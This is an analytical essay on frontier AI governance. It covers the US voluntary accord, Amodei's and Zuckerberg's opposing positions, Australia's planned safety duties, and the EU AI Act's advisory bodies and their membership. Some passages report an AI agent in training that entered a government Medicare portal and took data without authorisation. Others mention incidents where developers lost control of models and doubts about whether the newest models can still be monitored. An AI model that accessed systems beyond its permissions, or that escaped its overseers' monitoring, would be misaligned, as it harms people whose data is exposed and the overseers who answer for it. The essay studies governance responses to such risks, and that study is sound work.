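Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that the company leaders had drafted the principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Press accounts of the signing mention no consultation of anyone outside the companies and the government. The White House had asked for industry consensus, and Meta and Nvidia signed, but the text creates no outside body.

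The wording of the third point limits what an audit can find. In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so weak controls that work as designed would pass. Under the four points, the auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board, with no mention of publication.

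A company that breaks the commitment faces no stated penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies would police each other. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the voluntary approach and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that broke a public promise. That would work best for specific promises, because it is easier to establish whether a company hired an auditor by a certain date than whether its controls were "robust".

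The companies have since set some deadlines. A White House task force on AI, which adopted its charter in October, met them on 3 December. Each agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to hold the board committee's review by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies have no deadline for completing an audit, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Still, two months from signature to a timetable is fast, and the government now has some part in the follow-up. The task force has also asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risk that will cover model control and accountability,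 according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

### The antitrust objection

Amodei asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver so that leading developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, answered that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", or keeping competitors out, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

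A hypothetical example shows why the companies want to coordinate and why that worries a competition authority. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both spend an extra month on testing. If only one tests, it loses 2, while the other gains 6 by releasing early. If both release early, neither gains anything. Each does better by releasing early whatever the other does, so without an agreement both release early and gain nothing. A promise to test does not change this, because a developer can still raise its gain from 3 to 6 by breaking it, but a penalty of more than 3 for breaking the promise would.

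Two AI companies that agree to test for a month are in the same position as two shops that agree to keep prices high. In both cases, the parties gain by agreeing, are tempted to cheat and need a way to punish cheating. An industry body strong enough to make rivals slow down therefore has the powers that a cartel would want. A body without those powers raises fewer legal concerns but achieves less.

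Supporters can reply that agreeing on how to test a model for dangerous abilities is very different from agreeing on prices, and that a narrow waiver could cover only the testing. This reply is persuasive for shared test methods and incident reports, but weaker for a coordinated slowdown, which holds back new products even if the reason is safety. Government oversight helps because officials who approve each rule can refuse one that mainly hurts competitors. Hassabis's version would have such officials but the planned Authority would not, so the objection is stronger against the Authority.

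Ferguson's comment is about the companies' motives and does not show that any particular standard would harm competition. The Authority has not yet published a standard for him to examine. But he is also a vice chair of the task force that follows up the Joint Commitment, so the official most openly suspicious of the companies' motives will be watching if they meet to agree on standards, as the White House wants.

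### The fear of barriers for open-weight developers

Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters so that anyone can run and change the models. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the Authority will shut these developers out. The expected scope gives them grounds, because Meta and many open-source developers would probably not face assessment in the first round but could come under the standards later if their models reached the threshold. The founders might therefore write the rules without developers who could later have to follow them. The companies had not yet decided who could become a member.

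Even a fair-minded founder could write a standard that suits its own business. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly run their models on computers they control, so they can correct a fault after release or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer cannot recall copies others have downloaded. If a standard required developers to fix dangerous faults within a week, the founders would find it burdensome, but their open competitors would be unable to comply. The difference in risk is real, however, so a good standard might have to be stricter for open models before release. Outsiders would need to see the reasons for such a rule to judge whether it was motivated by caution or self-interest.

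Hassabis would address part of this by giving open-source representatives seats on the board, exempting every model below the frontier, including those of start-ups and universities, and letting any organisation qualify as a frontier developer by building a good enough model. The protection the exemption offers depends on the thresholds, which he wants the body to update as AI improves. If they rise with the best models, a newcomer that trails the leaders stays exempt, but so does a model with abilities that seemed dangerous a year earlier. If they stay fixed at the level where models become dangerous, every serious competitor will eventually cross them and have to pass tests that the incumbents helped to design.

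## The case for binding rules first, and for leaving safety to each company

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagree about whether a government should be able to stop an AI release, but neither position leaves much of a role for consultation. Amodei wants a regulator that can block a dangerous model. Zuckerberg wants each company to make its own decisions and bear the consequences of its own mistakes, which leaves no common standard for outsiders to comment on.

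### An aviation regulator for AI

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the most capable models to aeroplanes, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. He would base AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation safety regulator. A qualified third party would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the model's release, but only because of those four risks.

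Amodei did not always want binding rules. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He had seen the same problem in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. He thinks that if a company fixes its requirements in advance, the ones that hardly matter may well take up 95% of the effort. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first. Amodei now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview.

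The essay gives consultation no formal role. Amodei regards public worry about AI as democratic accountability at work, so in his account the public pushes politicians to act but does not advise the regulator. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published with the essay, gives consultation a small role. An agency would review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, with input from industry, academia, other governmental bodies and civil society. The framework does not require the agency to reply to them. Their advice would concern who must follow the rules, which is a narrower question than how much risk the public should bear.

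Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said the plan went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The investor David Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei answered such critics by saying that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as slowing technology down.

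### Who decides what is safe enough

Amodei uses aviation as the model for a power to stop releases but does not explain how an aviation authority develops its standards. Under Anthropic's framework, each developer writes its own safety policy, names the standards it relies on and assesses its own models. An independent evaluator then publishes a review of that assessment. The agency can intervene if either the developer or the evaluator finds a "significant risk of catastrophic harm".

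If the agency leaves "significant" undefined, developers and their evaluators will in effect decide how much risk the public bears. The framework's suggestion of rulemaking would allow the agency to define the word, but it would then be writing a safety standard. Companies will lobby over the definition and campaigners will want a say, so the arguments about balanced membership and published reasons apply to Amodei's regulator too. A court might also make the agency justify its definition, as American courts do with air-quality rules.

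A British House of Commons committee says ministers should decide which risks society accepts because they are accountable to Parliament, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The government's AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the ministers' decisions, with powers to pause risky training and prohibit releases. This arrangement would make ministers answerable for the level of risk, but it does not settle whom they should consult before choosing it.

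### What the regulator could find out for itself

A regulator also needs evidence to justify blocking a model. In Anthropic's framework, the agency would work from the developer's published documents and the independent evaluator's review. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and question its staff, which is far more access than most outsiders have today. But the evaluator's main task is to review the developer's own report, and the developer chooses the evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may look for a lenient one. It suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best at random, and that a common industry fund could pay them.

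Under "cabined discretion", one of the framework's options, the agency could not act on its own assessment of a model's risk. It could act only if required documents were missing, the evaluator was unqualified or biased, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the developer or evaluator had found a significant risk. If government scientists discovered that a model could help design a pathogen after the developer and a competent evaluator had both concluded that it could not, the agency would have no grounds to block the model. The option guards against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions, which is a reasonable worry, but an agency bound by it would gain little from having its own experts.

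A staff shortage could weaken the regulator as much as any legal limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework built around a mandatory test by CAISI, the federal testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the test. The requirement is therefore effective only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to test models on time. If it could finish four tests in a quarter when developers had six models ready, two would be released untested. Under a regulator with Amodei's blocking power, those models would wait in a queue instead, and companies would press the regulator to approve them quickly.

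### Australia's November proposal

Australia has gone further than the United States towards a regulator of this kind. In July 2026 *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, announced a set of Australian Standards for AI. Computer Weekly reported that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, compared the move to the country's national approach to civil aviation in the 1920s. A new Office of AI in his department will draft the standards, and Information Age reported that a bill should reach parliament in early 2027.

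On 10 November the government said that the law would include safety duties for every "frontier AI" company operating in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's account of the announcement, lists six. Companies would have to

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
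- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules.

A new regulator could impose "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would assess the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The announced powers do not include blocking a release, so the plan is weaker than Amodei's.

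The government has decided that there will be duties and will consult on much of what they mean. As Piper Alderman points out, the government has yet to settle which companies count as frontier developers, what an evaluator may see, which risks are "serious" and which incidents companies must report. It has not said how large the penalties will be or whether directors could face them. Nor has it defined "rapidly", which could mean a day or a month. Companies that fail to stop the law could still weaken it substantially during consultation. According to the law firm Gadens, the government planned to consult industry on the details of the standards, and to consult the public before the standards went to National Cabinet, where federal and state leaders meet.

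Outside advice may already have influenced the plan. A parliamentary committee on AI wrote to Albanese on 12 October, and each of the six duties matches a recommendation in its letter, but officials may already have been drafting the same duties. The committee also wanted wider limits on how authorities could use companies' voluntary disclosures against them. The November announcement of the safety duties did not mention this recommendation, although the government separately agreed to explore a similar idea. Because ministers had no duty to explain departures from advice, readers cannot tell whether they rejected the committee's version or postponed it.

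The boldest proposal for reducing a regulator's dependence on company data is in the committee's final report, which recommends placing evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). Companies that train their models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes, so Australia would often rely on what foreign evaluators were allowed to see. Australia would also need enough qualified people of its own. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked of the November plan, "Where are those people in the plan?"

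### Leaving safety to each company

Zuckerberg set out the opposite view on X on 15 September, three days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that every AI company has both a duty and a reason to go no faster than safe training allows, according to Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He argued that a company whose model causes harm faces "significant" liability, and that one that neglects alignment will fall behind because customers want agents they can trust. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse agent to make it more secure, without asking rivals to do the same. In the same post, he wrote that Meta also uses independent evaluators in several areas and that "other labs can just do this too", according to Thomas's *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (2026).

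Zuckerberg's deeper objection is to concentrated power. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, his essay of August 2026, asks whether a few institutions will control superintelligence or everyone will have it. It also warns, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported, that a policy delaying American releases "even by a month" could help foreign competitors. Meta delayed Muse by several months, so one company can evidently bear a delay it chooses. Zuckerberg could answer that a rule holding back every American developer at once is more dangerous. Instead of a regulator, Meta's own board will approve the company's safety criteria for releases and check whether releases meet them.

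Two weeks after his post, Zuckerberg signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. He can evidently accept shared principles if they are voluntary and each company applies them itself.

The Trump administration also resists binding rules, though it has encouraged voluntary standards. In March it asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and an executive order of 2 June set up federal reviews of frontier models that are voluntary for developers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. In September President Trump said the country already had guardrails and that China would benefit from doubts about AI. The states have been cautious too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that their strictest bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

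Overriding state law could undermine Zuckerberg's argument, because much American liability law is state law. Meta had just agreed to pay up to $18 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle state lawsuits that accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children. The House draft would override only state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. But a broader version that also barred ordinary negligence claims would remove the threat that he says keeps companies careful.

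### How outsiders would notice a failure

Liability works only if somebody discovers the harm, traces it to a company and wins in court. Suppose a month of extra testing costs a developer 10 and prevents expected harm of 20. The testing is worth doing, but the developer will do it only if its chance of having to pay for any harm it causes is above one half. At a lower chance, the damages it expects to pay for skipping the month are less than the 10 it saves.

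Liability is also weakest for the catastrophic risks that worry Amodei most, because a developer cannot pay more than it has. If the expected harm of 20 comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage worth 20,000, a developer worth 5,000 can lose at most 5 on average. It will skip the testing even if victims are certain to win.

The incident the Australian government cites for its plan is a hard case for Zuckerberg's view. On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a government portal for Medicare statistics and took information without authorisation. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that OpenAI did not detect the breach until August. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the government in September by writing to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day. The model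 was a prototype in training, so no customer could have punished OpenAI by choosing another product. Albanese called the direct effects minor, and Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* noted that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response, but neither competition nor liability had exposed the failure.

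The Medicare breach is also awkward for Amodei, because it happened during training and a test before release would have come too late. Anthropic's framework would give developers 15 days to report a critical incident, but only from the day they discover it. The breach might not have qualified as a critical incident. It caused no death or injury, so it would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Australia's plan to require security controls at every stage of development fits this incident better, as does the British committee's call for safeguards during training.

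Zuckerberg's approach also makes companies hard to compare. Developers told the British committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that the developers used different thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them. Two companies can therefore both call a model safe and mean different things. Independent evaluators help less if each company decides what they examine. Even a system based on liability would work better with a shared standard, because it would help a court judging negligence to know what competent developers normally do.

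### What would change each side's mind

Amodei says he would support stricter measures if the most powerful models came to resemble nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. His reasons for waiting in 2024 suggest that he could turn away from binding rules if they had the fault he feared then, with mandatory tests taking up most of a developer's effort while serious incidents kept arising from risks that nobody had thought to test. If outsiders had warned of those risks and the agency had not asked them, he would have reason to give consultation a larger role.

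Zuckerberg's view would be hard to maintain if a company neglected alignment and still gained customers, or if a model caused serious harm and nobody could make its developer pay. He and the administration also fear falling behind China. Australia's rules could test part of that fear by showing whether mandatory evaluation delays releases and, if so, whether American companies lose customers to Chinese ones.

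## Whether rules on balanced membership change who is heard

The argument for balanced advisory bodies depends on membership rules bringing in people who would otherwise be absent. The EU's AI Act allows a rough test of this because its rules differ between bodies. It requires balance on the Advisory Forum but only encourages it on JTC 21, the committee that drafts harmonised standards, and it keeps AI companies off the Scientific Panel. The comparison is limited because these bodies do different jobs and the Forum has met only twice.

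### How the Advisory Forum got its members

Article 67 of the Act requires the membership to be balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, between smaller and larger firms. It lists industry, start-ups, small and medium-sized firms, civil society and academia as groups to include, but does not set a number of seats for any of them. The European Commission appoints the members, and the article does not assign anyone to check its choices.

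The European Commission selected 174 members from more than 700 applications, or about one in four. Applications closed in September 2025, and the Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). According to the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2026), they join five permanent members: FRA itself, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

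The Commission must consult the Forum when it prepares a standardisation request or drafts common specifications (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC sit on the Forum, so they will help advise the Commission on requests addressed to them.

The wait for the appointments may have mattered more than the wording of the balance rule. While the signatories of the April letter were asking for a timetable, work continued without the Forum's advice. ECNL's examples include the guidelines on prohibited practices and on high-risk systems. Another example is the AI Omnibus, the package of amendments that postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The Council, where national governments vote, gave the Omnibus its final approval on 29 June, according to a press release that Gardhouse and colleagues cite. That was ten days after the Forum's first meeting. The Commission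 had also issued both of its AI standardisation requests before the Forum existed.

A balance rule does nothing while the body it governs has no members, and Article 67 sets no deadline for appointing them.

### What 36 seats are worth

ECNL counts 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits, which is 20.7% of the 174, or 20.1% of all 179. It objects that only a fifth of the seats go to groups that work on rights and the public interest.

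This doesn't show that the Commission broke the rule. Article 67 requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and universities presumably count as non-commercial. The 174 would split evenly if 51 of those outside the 36 non-profits were academic or otherwise non-commercial, but the Commission's announcement gives no breakdown. The figure of 36 could also overstate the number of public interest groups, because trade associations often have non-profit status. Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* names several trade associations on the Forum, including the technology lobby DigitalEurope. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI also have seats.

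In July, ECNL was still asking how the Forum would vote. If all 174 appointed members voted and the 36 non-profits opposed an opinion that everyone else supported, the vote would be 138 to 36 in favour.

| Voting rule | Votes needed to adopt | Votes needed to block | Can 36 members block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 88 | 87 | No, 51 short |
| Two-thirds | 116 | 59 | No, 23 short |
| Four-fifths | 140 | 35 | Yes |

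Turnout could change this if the two-thirds threshold applied to votes cast. The non-profits could then block an opinion if all 36 of them voted and no more than 107 votes were cast in total. The members adopted their rules of procedure on 16 November, but the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* does not give the voting thresholds.

A veto would have limited force, though, because the Forum only advises. If members blocked an opinion, the Commission could still act without it. The non-profits would probably gain more from a right to publish dissents.

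The election of the co-chairs is better evidence that the rule has had an effect. Article 67 applies its balance criteria to the two co-chairs as well as to the members. Without the rule, one side could have won both posts. On 16 November the Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which had signed the April letter about the delay, to represent non-commercial views. Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents commercial views.

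The Forum is also so large that if every member spoke in a two-hour plenary discussion, each would have about 40 seconds. Much of the real discussion will have to take place in smaller groups, as it did in November, and Article 67 does not require these to be balanced. A group of ten drawn by lot from the 174 appointed members would include no non-profit about one time in eleven. Members will probably choose their groups instead, and small charities can't join many.

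Because the Forum gives opinions on request, it depends on others for its agenda. In November the AI Office presented possible subjects for advice, and members discussed either AI companions or AI agents. The official account mentions no opinion so far. Nobody has to reply to the Forum's opinions, but the Forum must publish an annual report on its activities, where it could list the advice that received no reply.

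### The Scientific Panel and its alerts

The 60 members of the Scientific Panel advise mainly on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider during their two-year term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban does not apply before the term, so a person who had left a developer a month earlier could qualify. Members must declare their interests, and the declarations are public.

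The panel also has quotas by nationality. Each EU country, as well as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have between one and three experts, and nationals of these countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats. The Commission may leave a country out if it has no suitable applicant or if including one would leave gaps in expertise. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), Kai Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, urged the Commission to use that exception and doubted that very small countries could each supply an expert on the most advanced models.

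The European Commission kept closely to the quotas, according to its published list of members. All 27 EU countries have at least one expert and none has more than three. Nationals of the EU, Iceland and Norway hold 49 seats, one more than the minimum of 48. A membership rule can evidently change who sits on a body when it sets a number that anyone can check. Article 67 sets no such number for civil society. The list cannot show whether the quotas reduced the panel's expertise, as Zenner feared.

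The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert". It can send one to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. It can also do so if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for being treated as a systemic risk. An alert goes through these steps:

1. Members prepare it, on their own initiative if they wish. They must describe the facts and give their reasons.
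2. At least half the members plus one, so 31 out of 60, vote to send it.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to deal with it. If the office asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives.
4. The AI Office either tells the AI Board and uses its powers, for instance to demand documents from the developer, or closes the alert.

The Regulation does not require the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert, although more is at stake there than in two refusals that the office must explain. It must give reasons if it turns down a national authority's request for the panel's help, and it must explain to the panel any refusal to request information from a developer on the panel's behalf. The drafters therefore knew how to impose a duty to explain when they left it out for alerts.

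Suppose that 35 experts vote to warn the AI Office that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and the office closes the alert after twelve days. The experts would not know whether officials doubted the evidence, thought the developer's safeguards were good enough or had nobody free to investigate, so they could hardly improve the alert and send it again. The public might not hear of it, because the Regulation lists the panel's opinions and recommendations for publication but does not mention alerts.

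Rules on pay and access to documents also limit what the panel can do by itself. Experts are paid for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the Regulation provides no pay for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. To see a developer's documents, the expert in charge of a task needs the backing of a third of the panel (20 members, including the expert), and must then convince the AI Office that the task cannot be done without the documents.

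The European Commission mentions no alert on its page about the panel, last updated on 5 November. But the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, and about whether people can still monitor the newest ones. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on much the same subjects. The overlap is only weak evidence of the panel's influence, since the AI Office had already sent its first formal requests to developers in August.

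### Who sits on JTC 21

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 participants from LinkedIn and other public sources. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the 143.

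The count is incomplete. The Commission told the researchers that more than 200 experts took part, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number at over 300. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to assume a bias in who declares their membership online. I would be less confident if the sample relied on people who advertise their work, because consultants have more reason to do that than civil servants.

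According to the European Commission, however, a newer survey shows that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. A task group within JTC 21 sent members the questionnaire in March 2025. Two months earlier, the Commission had accepted, in its answers to Corporate Europe Observatory, that industry was still the majority. The survey results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot see how many people replied or who counted as independent.

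How consultants are classified could explain the whole difference. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had called themselves independent, company employees would fall to 38% of the 143 people, and everybody else would make up 62%. Outsiders cannot tell whether a consultant is independent or working for a developer.

Corporate Europe Observatory also looked at the national committees that decide how each country votes in JTC 21. The table shows the Observatory's counts beside ECNL's figure for the Forum.

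| Body | Members counted | Share from civil society or non-profits |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory Forum | 174 | 21% |
| JTC 21 | 143 | 9% |
| French national AI committee | Not given | 4% |
| British national AI committee | 89 | 2% |

The Forum, where the AI Act requires balance, has by far the highest share. The rule may be the cause, but the Commission might have chosen a mixed group without it. The Commission has not said how many of the 700 applications came from civil society, so outsiders cannot tell whether those groups were more or less likely to be selected than companies. The categories also differ slightly between counts.

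Shares of seats probably understate the advantage of large companies on JTC 21. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies, while a small charity can usually join only one. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Another said that about twenty people in a national committee follow the work and at most five write the standards. Both experts were anonymous, but a named former representative of the European consumer organisation BEUC also described experts from different countries defending the same company's comments.

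Secrecy makes this worse. JTC 21 meetings identify speakers by name and country. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European trade union confederation produces to open up the process, says that all ongoing projects are confidential. By contrast, Lupa.cz reported that Lukáš Benzl, who chairs the Czech AI association, openly says he will represent its members on the Forum. Officials can discount his advice accordingly, which they can't do with a consultant whose client they don't know.

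Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to adopt rules like those for the European Commission's expert groups, which cover balance, conflicts of interest and openness. The Commission replies that the conflict rules would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of technical knowledge. This is a good argument against copying the conflict rules, but not against a balance rule, since the Advisory Forum has one and its members include OpenAI and Google.

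### Who pays, and how late the standards are

Experts on JTC 21 usually pay for their own travel and hotels, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and joining a national delegation means paying membership fees to the national body. These costs matter little to a multinational. The EU gives annual grants to the four organisations that represent other groups, averaging €1.65 million for small firms, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for the environment and €366,000 for workers (ETUC). The grants have to cover all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. The Commission says the grants offset most of the organisations' costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory calls the funding often insufficient. An organisation may be able to cover the costs of the meetings it attends but not afford to attend more.

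Even so, funded outsiders have gained some influence without a binding balance rule. The small-business organisation chairs the working group that handles the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer body has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. But none of the four can vote on the finished drafts, so they must persuade people in the working groups before a text reaches the national delegations.

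The Commission wanted the standards in 2025. The one that arrived in October 2026, more than three years after the first request, covers only one of the ten subjects on the original list. An expert active in the committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies had pushed to use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, and that the dispute delayed work on that subject by over a year. Some of those interviewed suspected the companies of wanting delay because they are stronger in international committees, but nobody has proved this. The expert's account gives some reason to doubt that wider membership is what slows a committee down, since on that account the dispute began with a proposal from the best-resourced members.

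Delay can also change who is heard. In February 2026 the European Commission said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards. Officials would then write text that JTC 21 was meant to write. The Commission must consult the Forum on standardisation requests and common specifications, but this duty may not extend to such guidance.

### The NIST consortium and America's "fairly balanced" rule

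The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a consortium in 2024 to gather outside views on how to measure AI safety. It grew to about 280 members, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name, gave it six task groups and invited more organisations to join. Applicants need relevant technical abilities, and NIST admits them on a first-come, first-served basis.

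This method is open to everyone in principle, but it favours organisations with staff who watch for government notices. If fifty companies apply in the first week and a disability charity hears about the call a month later, the method gives NIST no reason to hold a place for the charity. FedScoop also reports that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so outsiders can't tell which members speak or whether NIST acts on what they say.

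The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the membership of federal advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee performs. It also generally requires open meetings and public records. The Act applies to groups that an agency sets up or uses to obtain advice. Members of the NIST consortium sign agreements to work with the agency on measurement, so NIST may regard the group as a research partnership that falls outside the Act.

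Courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce rules on balanced membership. In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* (1989), consumer groups complained that a food safety committee had members from industry but no consumer advocates. They lost on appeal. One of the three judges thought the committee was balanced enough, another thought the law gave courts no standard to apply, and the third would have ruled for the consumer groups.

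Other appeal courts have since disagreed about whether judges can review a committee's balance. In *Cargill v. United States* (1999), the Fifth Circuit held that they could. The Ninth Circuit held that they could not in *Center for Policy Analysis on Trade and Health v. Office of the United States Trade Representative* (2008), where a health group wanted public health interests represented on a trade committee. The court found no meaningful standard for deciding which views a committee had to include. The same problem would arise for a committee on testing AI models, because "fairly balanced" could mean a balance between companies and campaigners, between large and small developers, or between people who fear catastrophe and people who worry more about discrimination.

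A challenge has a better chance when one side is missing entirely. In *NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington ruled that a presidential commission on policing broke the balance rule because all its members came from law enforcement. He ordered it to stop work until it complied. A body with even a few critics would be much harder to challenge. By that standard, the EU's Advisory Forum would probably be safe, since it has 36 non-profits and a civil society co-chair.

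## Whether consultation changes the text of a standard

A group can hold a seat or send comments and still have no effect on what a standard requires. Most research on this covers American federal regulation, because the procedure leaves a record. An agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts written comments from anyone, and then publishes a final rule. Researchers can compare the two texts and see whose requests the changes match. In AI, the closest equivalent is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, since its drafters published three drafts before the final version. JTC 21's working drafts are confidential, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison for harmonised standards.

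### Studies of comments and final rules

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It coded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation, and whether the final rule moved in that direction from the proposal. Only business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose. If that pattern holds elsewhere, bringing more non-industry commenters into a consultation might reduce industry's influence on the text even when those commenters get nothing they ask for.

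A larger study, Haeder and Yackee's *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), found a similar tilt toward business at a later stage, when the White House budget office reviews a rule. Across more than 1,500 regulations, lobbying was associated with changes to the text. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

Part of the explanation may be who writes the detailed comments. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied ninety Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances and found that regulated firms sent the vast majority of the comments detailed enough to influence officials, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. Officials can do much more with a comment that offers replacement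 wording and cost figures than with a letter that just asks for a stronger rule.

Other groups do sometimes succeed. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* reports the political scientist Maraam Dwidar's finding that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. This fits the theory of opposed advisers, in which a request carries more weight when people who usually disagree support it. Such coalitions may also succeed because of what they ask for, since a charity and a trade association will mostly join forces over changes that few people oppose.

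Newer studies can cover far more text. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) gathered all the public comments that a representative sample of interest groups submitted between 2000 and 2016, then used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of the groups' suggested wording reappeared in agency rules. A copied sentence is better evidence of influence than a general shift towards stricter or looser regulation. But the software misses ideas that an agency adopts in its own words, and it cannot distinguish vital clauses from trivial ones.

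Comparing a proposed rule with the final one does not reveal pressure applied before the proposal was published. Suppose an agency intends to require outside tests for ten kinds of risk. A developer objects in a private meeting, and the published proposal covers only five. Campaigners then ask for all ten, and the final rule covers six. A researcher who had only the two published texts would credit the campaigners with adding one test and the developer with nothing, although the developer had kept four tests out of the rule.

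Comments that ask for no change cause a similar problem. A company that likes a proposal will ask the agency to keep it. If the agency does, the researcher finds no change and records no influence, even if the company's comment stopped the agency from making a change that someone else wanted.

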